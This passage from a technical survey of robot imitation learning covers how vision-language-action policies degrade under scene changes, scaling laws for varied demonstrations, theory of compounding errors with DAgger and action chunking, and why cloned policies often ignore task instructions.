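Pumacay and colleagues extended this approach to 20 simulated tasks and 14 kinds of change, including the friction and mass of objects. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded without any of these changes, and tested a fifth system that needs none. Single changes cut success by 30 to 50% of its original value, and all the changes together cut it by at least 75%. Changing the target object's colour, changing the lighting and adding extra objects reduced success the most, while changing the size of objects mattered less. Moving the camera hurt the policies that used flat images, but not the two that first rebuilt the scene in three dimensions from depth cameras.

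They also trained one of the policies on a real arm, with five demonstrations for each of four tasks. Changing the object's colour reduced the policy's success by 82.6%, but changing the object's size did no harm. With the new colour, the policy often estimated the grasp position and angle incorrectly, even though the correct grasp had not changed.

#### LIBERO-Plus

By 2025, several policies succeeded in more than 95% of episodes on LIBERO, whose test scenes closely match the demonstrations. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such vision-language-action models, or variants of them, on LIBERO scenes changed in seven ways. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the ten under six of the changes. The last row is calculated from the results for all ten.

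| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
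| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average fall, all ten (points) | – | 62 | 60 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

The seventh change, rewording the instruction, cost 25 points on average, partly because some models hardly used the instruction.

Some of the changes are large, although the abstract describes them as modest. The camera can move up to twice as far away or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene. These changes affect only the fixed camera, which helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT does so much better with a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of episodes using the wrist camera. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

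The layout column combines two changes with different effects. For five of the models, including π0, adding objects to the table made little difference, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually is. This is plausible, because position works as well as redness as a shortcut when the target is always in about the same place. However, moving the target also changes the reach required, so success would also fall if a model located the object correctly but could not produce the new movement.

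More recent models do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus for the model ABot-M0, which had no training on the changed scenes. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026), which did not need large-scale robot pretraining, reaches 98.2% and 87.8%, about two points ahead of π0.5 on the changed scenes. The ΔWAM model succeeds in 96.2% of episodes with a new starting pose, while none of the ten models from 2025 did much better than 50% on these. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects are still difficult for it.

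The studies disagree about what happens when two changes occur together. Suppose one change alone leaves 80% of the original successes and another leaves 60%. If their effects were independent, both together would leave 48%. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, most pairs were about as hard as the harder change alone, which would leave about 60% in this example. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT on each pair they tested and consistently found less success than expected from independent effects, which would leave under 48%. The two groups used different policies and different changes, and neither experiment explains why their results differ.

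#### RoboCasa-Shift

Most of these comparisons are between average success rates. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead ran matched versions of each episode that had the same kitchen, starting state and random seed and differed in only one factor. They tested GR00T N1.5 on four long household tasks, such as washing lettuce, with four kinds of change at three strengths, for a total of 1,040 runs including the unchanged episodes. These were the only four of 16 candidate tasks on which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unchanged episodes.

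Average success was 73.8% in the unchanged kitchens. Increasingly blurred images lowered it to 55%, 22.5% and then zero. Shifting the robot's base by a few centimetres and degrees lowered it by 8, 15 and 26 percentage points. Turning the fixed camera by up to 10 degrees reduced it by at most 19 points, and dimming the lights made almost no difference on average.

The averages don't show how many individual episodes changed outcome. With the smallest camera turn, average success stayed the same, but 8 of the 80 episodes ended differently, with four new failures and four new successes. Under the dimmest lighting, 18 outcomes changed. A long task offers many chances for a slightly different image to make a grasp succeed or fail, so some of these reversals probably have little to do with lighting or camera angle in particular.

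The policy also failed at different stages of the task depending on the change. A medium camera turn and a light blur each lowered the success rate by 19 points. Among episodes that had succeeded before the change, 19% of the failures with the turned camera came before the task's first milestone, compared with 36% with the light blur. With the strongest blur, all 59 failures came before that milestone. A policy that fails this early can probably no longer locate the object, whereas a later failure may come from a small positioning error. These results are for one policy in simulation. Wang and colleagues tried two others, but they succeeded in only one and two of 40 unchanged episodes, too few to measure a drop.

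The ranking of changes also depends on how strong each one is, and there is no common scale for comparing a 10-degree camera turn with an amount of blur. Moving the camera is among the worst changes in LIBERO-Plus, where the movement can be large, but a much milder one in RoboCasa-Shift.

### Varied data as the remedy

If the demonstrations include blue mugs, red cloths and several tables, fewer shortcuts will fit the data. Xie and colleagues found in simulation that increasing the number of training scenes from 5 to 100 reduced the gap in success rate between training scenes and changed scenes from as much as 40 percentage points to less than 10.

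Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations recorded in changed scenes, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9 to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3% with a new starting pose. Pumacay and colleagues also saw a partial recovery with a policy that succeeded in 34.5% of unchanged episodes and 6.4% of episodes with all the changes at once. Training on the same number of demonstrations, with all the changes included, raised success in the changed episodes to 27.5%. In both experiments the researchers had chosen the changes in advance, so the training data covered the kinds of change in the test.

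#### How many rooms and objects?

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, took the opposite approach and collected data in many ordinary places, letting everything vary at once. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which are easy to carry between rooms, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Each policy was a Diffusion Policy for a single task, which in the main experiments was either pouring water from a bottle into a mug or placing a computer mouse on its pad.

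For each task they varied the number of training rooms and objects from 1 to 32 and tested in eight new rooms, with new objects, or both. Testers gave points for each step of the task, which were then scaled so that 1 is a perfect score. The shortfall from a perfect score follows a rough power law:

1 − score ≈ β N^(−α)

When each of N training rooms has its own object and the policy is tested in a new room with a new object, the fit gives α = 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse task. Halving the shortfall then takes about 3.3 times as many rooms for pouring and 2.8 times as many for the mouse task. Lin and colleagues predict from the fit that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would need 1,191 room-object pairs, but they have not tested this. Each fit uses only six points, too few to show whether the shortfall would level off before reaching zero.

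More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per room-object pair, which meant about 400 in total with eight pairs and 1,600 with 32. Using more objects in each room helped only when there were few rooms. With one training room, using four objects instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36, but with 16 rooms the extra objects made no difference.

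They then tried this recipe on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The recipe uses 32 rooms, with one object in each and 50 demonstrations per room, and four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In new rooms with new objects, the policies for all four tasks succeeded in 85 to 92.5% of trials, depending on the task. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so a rate of 90% has a Wilson interval of 77 to 96%.

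The new objects were always of a familiar kind, such as another bottle or another towel. Variety was also not the only ingredient. The image encoder was a large DINOv2 network, pretrained on ordinary images, and Lin and colleagues adjusted all of its weights during training on the robot task. They compared this with other ways of training the encoder for pouring, using data from all 32 rooms:

| Image encoder | Score in new rooms with new objects |
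|---|---|
| Pretrained on images, all weights fine-tuned | 0.90 |
| Pretrained on images, small add-on weights fine-tuned (LoRA) | 0.72 |
| Same network, from random weights | 0.03 |
| Pretrained on images, frozen | 0.00 |

Without image pretraining, demonstrations from thirty-two rooms were therefore of almost no use to this policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training from random weights, because about 1,800 demonstrations are probably far too few to determine the weights of a network this large. A smaller encoder might have done better from random weights, but the paper doesn't test this.

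#### How many homes?

Black and colleagues ran a related experiment with π0.5 on harder tasks. A wheeled robot with two arms had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that were not in its training data. They pretrained the model on demonstrations from other robots, then trained it on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of unique samples, so only the variety of homes changed.

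Average performance generally improved with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test homes themselves. In a separate test, the robot had to pick up a named object from a kitchen counter. Success also increased with the number of locations, but more slowly for kinds of object missing from the training data than for new examples of familiar kinds.

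### Can variety replace robot pretraining?

Lin and colleagues used no robot pretraining, so varied demonstrations and an encoder pretrained on images can be enough for a short task with a familiar kind of object. In the π0.5 experiment, however, even data from the test homes did not make up for missing pretraining. Black and colleagues also trained two versions without the pretraining on other data, one on the 104 locations and one on the test homes. Both did much worse than their pretrained counterparts, and the drop was larger for the version trained on the 104 locations.

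The difference may come from how much each policy had to learn. In the towel and charger experiments, each policy learned one short task from about 1,600 demonstrations. The π0.5 data had to cover several tasks, a moving base and two arms, and in homes each task can take minutes and involve many objects. But the experiments also differ in the robot, the network and the scoring, and nobody has yet run both recipes on the same task.

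Robot pretraining may work partly by adding variety. In the real-robot study by Xie and colleagues, only 35% of the demonstrations came from the same setting as the tests. The rest showed other places and skills, such as opening a fridge. Leaving them out hardly affected success in the original scene but lowered it under every kind of change. The researchers also cut the mixed data to the size of the same-setting data, which left far fewer demonstrations of picking things up. The resulting policy performed about as well under most changes as the one trained on all the mixed data, but its success rate with new surrounding objects fell from 75% to 44%.

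All of these policies were tested on tasks they had been trained to do. Lin and colleagues left new tasks out of their study because they expected that handling them would require demonstrations of thousands of tasks.

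## How small errors grow during a task

A cloned policy's errors can compound even when the object and the room are familiar. Theorists have worked out how much these errors can reduce performance over a whole episode. Depending on their assumptions, the reduction grows with the square of the episode's length, exponentially with the length, or not at all.

### The quadratic bound

The classic result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. An episode has T steps, and each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy is in control, and J(π*) is the cost when the expert is, meaning the demonstrator whom the policy copies. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's own episodes. A state is the full situation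 of the robot and the objects, which the theory assumes the policy can observe. Then:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see why, imagine that the expert and the policy start from the same state. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. The probability that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at step t on the expert's states. From then on the policy may be in states that the demonstrations never showed, and in the worst case it loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Adding this up over the episode gives:

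extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of steps that this error can spoil. The table applies this to a 100-step episode. The last two rows assume that ε is the same at every step and that errors are independent.

| T = 100 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors if none has after-effects, Tε | 0.1 | 2 |
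| Extra cost allowed by the bound, T²ε | 10 | 200 |
| Expected steps lost if the first error spoils the rest | 4.9 | 57.5 |
| Success rate if any error is fatal, (1 − ε)^T | 90% | 13% |

An episode of 100 steps can't cost more than 100, so the bound of 200 only means that the policy might fail completely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the total error does grow this fast in some problems. In one example, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last prediction, so one wrong prediction makes the following ones wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. By their formula, an error rate of 0.001 leads to about 4.7 wrong items in 100, and a rate of 0.02 to about 38.

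Many errors add much less to the total cost. If the gripper is a centimetre off but hasn't touched the mug, an expert who took over could correct it within a few steps, but the expert could do nothing once the mug had rolled off the table. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself then has an extra cost of at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when u is a small constant. But ordinary behaviour cloning reduces errors on the expert's states, which does not guarantee a low error rate on the states the policy reaches.

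### From moderate error to near-total failure

Suppose a policy has an error rate of 0.001 per step with the red mug and 0.02 with a blue bowl. A test that compared its actions with an expert's would show a small drop in accuracy, from 99.9% to 98%. If any error makes the task fail, the policy's success rate on a 100-step task is 90% with the mug and 13% with the bowl. On a 500-step task, it is 61% with the mug and almost zero with the bowl.

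Under the same model, a fivefold rise in the error rate would be enough to cut success from 58% to 6%, whatever the number of steps. *The Imitator Game* reported that fall in average success between training tasks and new ones. This doesn't establish that compounding caused the fall, because real errors are not independent, many of them are harmless, and a policy on a new task may be attempting the wrong thing altogether.

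The quadratic bound assumes that episodes start from the same distribution of states as the demonstrations, and it takes ε from the expert's states in those episodes. To apply it to the bowl, researchers would need to know ε on an expert's episodes with the bowl, but they do not have those episodes. The change of object raises ε, and the bound then gives an upper limit on the damage that an error rate of that size can do.

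### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a method by Ross and colleagues for reducing errors in the states that the policy itself reaches. A first policy trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task. The expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, including states the expert would never have reached. A second policy trains on the combined data and attempts the task, and the expert labels those states too. After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. If an early policy tends to tip the mug, later ones train on what to do with a tipped mug. Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose, but software supplied the right actions instead of an expert.

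After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds, so the bound is small only if the network can fit the awkward states as well as the good ones. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

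Labelling is the difficult part. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert effectively answers whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have been. A planning program can do this easily, but a person would have to give the right joint positions, perhaps 50 times a second, for an arm they are not steering. Early policies may also damage things, so the method lets the expert take control part of the time in the first rounds.

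Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that repeated rounds with the expert are unnecessary. They add random noise to the robot's movements during demonstrations but record the action the expert intended, so the recordings contain small errors and the recoveries from them. They leave some demonstrations free of noise because a policy trained only on noisy ones could drift from the expert's usual path. In simulated tests with a walking humanoid, this method reliably improved performance, while DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed too badly to visit useful states. The proof requires an expert who can recover from small disturbances. It also requires smooth dynamics, which contact with an object may violate.

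### When the length of the episode stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how well a policy performs after training on n demonstrations. They study the usual training objective, based on log π(a | o), which theorists call log-loss. If the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most:

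8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the range of the total reward for an episode, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. For a task that either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and episode length does not appear in the formula. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

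The proof uses the fact that minimising log-loss over all the steps amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole demonstrated episodes. This limits the chance that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. That chance is the same whichever of them controls the robot, because they are in identical states until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the policy's own therefore adds nothing to this bound, whereas it causes the second factor of T in the classic bound. In the model where every error is fatal, the result implies that ε must shrink as episodes get longer. This is plausible, since a longer demonstration gives the same network more actions to learn from.

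The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly, which is unlikely when the expert is a person. It also requires the policy to use the same network at every step, as almost all robot policies do. If each step has its own reward, R grows with T and so does the possible shortfall. If each step also has a separate policy, the shortfall can again grow with T². An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy, and the shortfall then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n.

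Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, copying experts trained by reinforcement learning. With rewards scaled to be independent of episode length, the robot's shortfall relative to its expert did not grow in longer episodes, and in BeamRider the shortfall shrank slightly. They also proved that, under these conditions, interactive methods such as DAgger can't improve on log-loss cloning in general. They still expect such methods to help in practice, for example when the network can't represent the expert exactly.

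### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Counting an action as right or wrong makes sense for a chess move but little sense for a joint angle, because a policy that outputs 30.001 degrees when the expert chose 30 would count as wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a policy can learn such actions to within a tiny distance and still be wrong at essentially every state. Guarantees based on exact agreement are then useless. For robot arms, the theory has to measure how far off an action is, and the results are much worse.

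Small errors can grow exponentially during a task even when the system is stable and the expert's policy is deterministic and smooth. Stable means that the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially, both when the robot does nothing and when the expert is in control. Smooth means that a small change in the state changes the action only slightly and without sudden bends. For some tasks of this kind, any learned policy that is also smooth and deterministic can have an error in use on the order of 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrations, where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, this factor is about 130. The growth stops only at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can bend. The result applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, and adding the same random noise to the actions in every state does not avoid it.

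#### Two systems that look alike

The proof relies on two systems that can't be distinguished using the demonstrations. The example below uses one setting of the paper's construction, in which the state is a pair of numbers (x, y) and the action is a pair (u, v).

| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.3x + 0.6y + v |
| System 2 | −0.95x + 0.3y + u | 0.6y + v |

If the robot does nothing, both systems settle at zero. In system 1, x would grow on its own, but it also changes y, which eventually brings x back to zero.

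In these demonstrations, x is always zero. Both experts choose u = −0.3y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks by 40% per step. The recordings from the two systems are identical and don't show how to react when x is not zero. Near zero, a smooth policy responds roughly linearly to x, so u = ax − 0.3y for some number a. The −0.3y term, which the policy has correctly copied, also cancels the influence of y that used to pull x back. Each step now multiplies x by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2.

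| Reaction a | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (the expert for system 1) | 0 | −2.15 |
| −0.125 | 1.075 | −1.075 |
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| 0.95 (the expert for system 2) | 2.15 | 0 |

The error grows if the multiplier's absolute value is greater than 1. No choice of a keeps that value below 1 in both systems, and even the best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the error grow by 7.5% per step. At that rate, an unchecked error of 0.1 mm would reach about 14 cm after 100 steps. The first small error in x comes from another part of the task, where the right action follows a complicated curve that the policy can only learn approximately.

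#### Ways out

The argument depends on the policy having a single fixed reaction a. A policy that alternates between a = −1.2 and a = 0.95 brings x back to zero within two steps in either system. A policy with memory can work out which system it is in from how x moves. Simchowitz and colleagues show that choosing randomly between the two reactions also limits the error, as does a deterministic policy whose output changes abruptly near x = 0. Knowing the dynamics would help too, because training could then rule out policies that make the system unstable.

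Plain behaviour cloning can also avoid exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough to include states where x is not zero, because they then show the right reaction. But if the system is unstable without the expert's control, there are tasks where no policy learned only from the expert's normal episodes can avoid exponential growth. This is why, for unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the data by adding noise.

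Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated system built from their proof. As training continued, a plain network's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Diffusion Policy did better, especially when it executed chunks of four or eight actions. The demonstrations showed only one way of doing the task, so Diffusion Policy's advantage did not come from being able to represent several ways. The system was designed as a worst case, and the proof does not imply that putting a mug on a shelf is equally hard. The proof does show that low error on held-out demonstrations can't guarantee a good policy, even when the system is stable and the expert is simple.

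Some vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA, divide the range of each action into bins and predict a bin instead of a continuous value. Log-loss guarantees can then apply again, but rounding adds an error at every step. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with episode length if the dynamics are stable and the bin probabilities change gradually with the state. A smooth deterministic policy does not necessarily meet the second condition, because a tiny change in the state can move its action into another bin.

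### Why action chunking helps

A policy that executes a chunk of actions ignores new observations until the chunk ends. This limits error growth in system 1, where errors grow because the policy reacts wrongly to each new observation. The system is stable when the robot carries out a fixed sequence of actions, so an error in x first grows by up to 60% and then fades, with about 9% of it left after 50 steps. The policy can react wrongly again only at the start of the next chunk.

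Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error over a whole episode is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the episode is. The minimum chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy, so fairly short chunks can be enough. To get the same protection, the policy must execute the chunk rather than, for example, predict ten actions, carry out the first and then predict again. In simulated tests on Tool Hang, a difficult task from the Robomimic benchmark, executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered less.

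Zhang and colleagues call chunking "not a silver bullet" because it depends on this stability. Robot arms are often stable in this way when the policy outputs target positions for the gripper and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, but an object about to tip over has no such controller.

#### Delayed policies

Lazzati and colleagues tested whether the robot needs to commit to a sequence of actions. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tried choosing the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates in per cent.

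| Tasks | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking, so committing to a sequence of actions was unnecessary there. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO did equally well whether or not it committed to a sequence.

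Old observations help partly because of how people demonstrate. In one task, the demonstrators moved the gripper to a drawer handle and paused before pulling. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a single-step policy can't distinguish its start from its end, and learns to start pulling with some probability at every step. An observation from before the pause makes it clear when to pull. Across LIBERO-90, an observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did. However, the tasks where this effect was strongest were not the ones where chunking helped most, so chunking must also help for other reasons.

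One reason that delays and action chunking can slow the growth of errors is that an older observation comes from a time when the policy had made fewer errors, so it is more like the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues construct a case in which a single-step policy's errors grow as 2^T over T steps. They prove that with a delay or chunk of k steps, the growth is at most on the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). When the actions are target positions that the arm reaches almost immediately, the rate is roughly T² for a single-step policy and T²/k with a delay or chunk, so k = 10 reduces the growth tenfold. The bounds are the same for delayed and chunked policies.

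Neither reason explains Tool Hang, where the delayed policy was 24 points worse than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to an ensemble effect, in which the errors of several predictors partly cancel out. A policy trained on chunks of 20 actions learns to predict the same action from 20 different observations, the current one and 19 earlier ones. A fixed delay uses only one of these predictions, while random delays use many, and they recovered most of the difference on Tool Hang. Combining several separately trained policies raised success further, to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6 to 41.5% on Transport. Three tasks on a real arm, with 50 trials per method, showed a similar pattern. Delayed policies did better than single-step ones but generally worse than chunking, and random delays matched or exceeded chunking.

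These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, close to the rate Zhao and colleagues used for ACT, delayed policies performed worse than chunking. Committing to a short sequence seems to matter at high rates, probably because a person does not make a new decision 50 times a second. Zhang and colleagues' stability proof covers executed chunks rather than delayed policies, so it can't explain the LIBERO-90 result alone. In both accounts, reacting to the newest observation at every step can make a policy worse.

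### What the remedies do for unseen objects and tasks

Adding noise during demonstrations, using an ensemble of policies and predicting actions in chunks can keep a slightly wrong grasp of a new object from turning into a failed episode, but they do much less to prevent the wrong grasp. The noise covers small deviations from the recorded movements, such as a gripper that arrives a little to one side, but it doesn't show the policy how to hold an unfamiliar bowl. An ensemble reduces errors that differ between its members, but if all of them have learned to reach for the reddest object, they will all reach for a red cloth instead of the bowl. Chunking can make such an error worse, because the robot finishes the wrong movement before it uses a new observation.

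DAgger can cover a new object if the expert labels the robot's attempts with it, but this means collecting new training data for that object. A robot can also learn to correct its errors by practising with a reward signal, which doesn't require an expert to label every state.

A robot can fail at a new task even when its errors don't compound. If someone asks it to pour out the mug and it puts the mug on the shelf, every action may be a good copy of a demonstrated one. The log-loss guarantee doesn't apply because the expert was demonstrating a different task, and stable dynamics don't teach the robot how to pour. Although ACT executes its actions in chunks, it failed in nearly all its zero-shot attempts in the simulated part of *The Imitator Game*.

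## Why a policy does not know what a new task asks for

A policy cloned only from demonstrations of putting a mug on a shelf will still shelve the mug when someone wants it emptied. Its only input is the observation, which can be identical for both tasks. More shelving demonstrations can't change this, so the policy needs a second input that specifies the task.

That input is usually a written instruction, but it can also be a goal image or a video. A goal image shows how the scene should look at the end. This works better for putting a mug on a shelf than for emptying one, because an empty mug may look the same as a full one from the side. A video of a person doing the task also shows the movement, but the policy has to convert the hand's motion into gripper motion.

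A policy trained by behaviour cloning can ignore the instruction it is given. Training only rewards it for correctly predicting what the demonstrator did, so if the image is enough to predict that, the policy doesn't need the instruction.

### Two tables and two instructions

Suppose a laboratory records 50 demonstrations of putting a full mug on a shelf at a white table and 50 of emptying one into a basin at a wooden table. Both tables have a full mug, a shelf and a basin. Table colour then predicts the task perfectly, so a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the data as well as one that uses it. The policy that ignores the instruction will put the mug on the shelf at the white table even when asked to empty it.

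Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, analyse this problem by writing the policy as a product, an approach they take from *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025):

π(a | o, ℓ) ∝ p(a | o) × p(ℓ | o, a)

The first factor, the vision-action prior, is the probability of each movement given the image alone. The second, the language term, is the probability of the instruction given the image and the movement. The table shows the formula applied to the instruction "pour out the mug" at the white table.

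| Training data | Movement | Vision-action prior | Language term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task per table | Shelve | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One task per table | Pour | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Both tasks at each table | Shelve | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both tasks at each table | Pour | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the data include both tasks at each table, only pouring has a nonzero product, so the policy pours. With one task per table, the data contain no demonstrations of pouring at the white table, so what the policy does there depends on how the network extrapolates. A network that relies on the table will shelve the mug, while one that relies on the instruction may pour it out. The second network's training loss is no lower than the first's.

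*LangForce* (2026) gives the general limit:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The left side is how much the instruction reduces the uncertainty about the action once the policy has the image. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. With one task per table, the right side is zero, so the instruction can't improve the predictions. The instruction can lower the loss on the white table by at most 0.20 per episode if 5% of the demonstrations there show pouring, and by at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if half of them do.

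Even 0.69 is a weak training signal. The instruction matters only where the two movements diverge, because once the arm has started towards the shelf, the image shows which task it is. Averaged over a 500-step episode, a gain of 0.69 is about 0.001 per step.

Xu and colleagues argue that training therefore tends to produce a policy that uses only the image, because such a policy is simpler. The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the one-task-per-table data well. It doesn't prove that training favours the image, because a policy that uses only the instruction would fit that data equally well. Only experiments can show which of the two a real network learns.

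### New combinations and new movements

An instruction can only select among movements that are possible under the vision-action prior. If the demonstrations include shelving a mug and pouring from a kettle, "pour out the mug" combines a known skill and a known object in a new way, and a policy that uses the instruction correctly might manage it. If no demonstration shows the arm tilting a container, the prior contains no suitable movement. Most tests of "unseen tasks" involve new combinations, so they test whether a policy picks the right object and skill more than whether it can produce a new movement.

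An early example is BC-Z, a policy that Google researchers presented in 2021 (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022). They collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks and tested the policy on new pairings of verbs and objects, such as "place grapes in ceramic bowl" and "push tray across the table". Most of the held-out tasks combined objects from two sets that had never appeared together in training. A frozen sentence encoder turned each instruction into 512 numbers, which the policy used to adjust the features it computed from the camera image.

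The BC-Z abstract reports an average success rate of 44% on 24 unseen tasks, but this excludes the tasks on which the policy never succeeded. The results table lists 28 held-out tasks. With one extra object in the scene, the policy succeeded at least once on 24 of them and averaged 38% across all 28. With four or five extra objects, the average was 32%. The BC-Z project page (2021) lists 21 tasks instead of 24, but 24 matches the results table.

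Success on training tasks was only 40%, so performance dropped little on the new combinations. The policy usually moved towards the right object and then failed in the last centimetre, for example by not closing the gripper. Jang and colleagues conclude that performance was limited more by control than by how the instruction was represented. Each table held 6 to 15 objects, so the policy could seldom infer the task from the image alone, which may be why it learned to use the sentence. When a video of a person replaced the sentence, success was 24% on training tasks and 4% on new ones.

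### When the instruction hardly matters

Some much newer policies hardly use the instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested VLAs that succeed in more than 90% of episodes on LIBERO, the benchmark they were trained on. When the researchers replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. The models could do each of two tasks separately, putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on, but they consistently failed when one instruction combined them.

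The benchmark also includes success rates. One of its changes swaps the positions of objects without changing the instruction, and another keeps the scene but changes the target object in the instruction. Xu and colleagues report that on four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero under both changes, while π0.5 averaged 21% with swapped positions and 1% with a different target.

π0.5's result on the LIBERO-Goal suite shows that an informative instruction doesn't solve the whole problem. The ten tasks in this suite share one scene, so a policy can't do well on them without the instruction, and π0.5 succeeds in 98% of ordinary episodes. With a different target object, it scored zero. To do well in training, it only had to tell ten sentences apart, and each sentence could serve as a label for one memorised movement.

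### MESA

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues object that LIBERO's training data encourage this kind of memorisation, so near-zero scores on its variants are of little use for comparing models. Their simulated benchmark has 70 training tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Every scene contains several objects and destinations that could form a valid task, so the image alone does not show which task the user wants.

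They also measure how often a policy does the wrong task. If S is the success rate and D is the share of episodes in which the policy fails but completes some other task in the scene, the language-following rate is:

L = S / (S + D)

The table gives both rates in per cent. The new combinations consist of subtasks from the training data. The new kinds of object do not appear in MESA's training data, although they may appear in the data used to pretrain the models.

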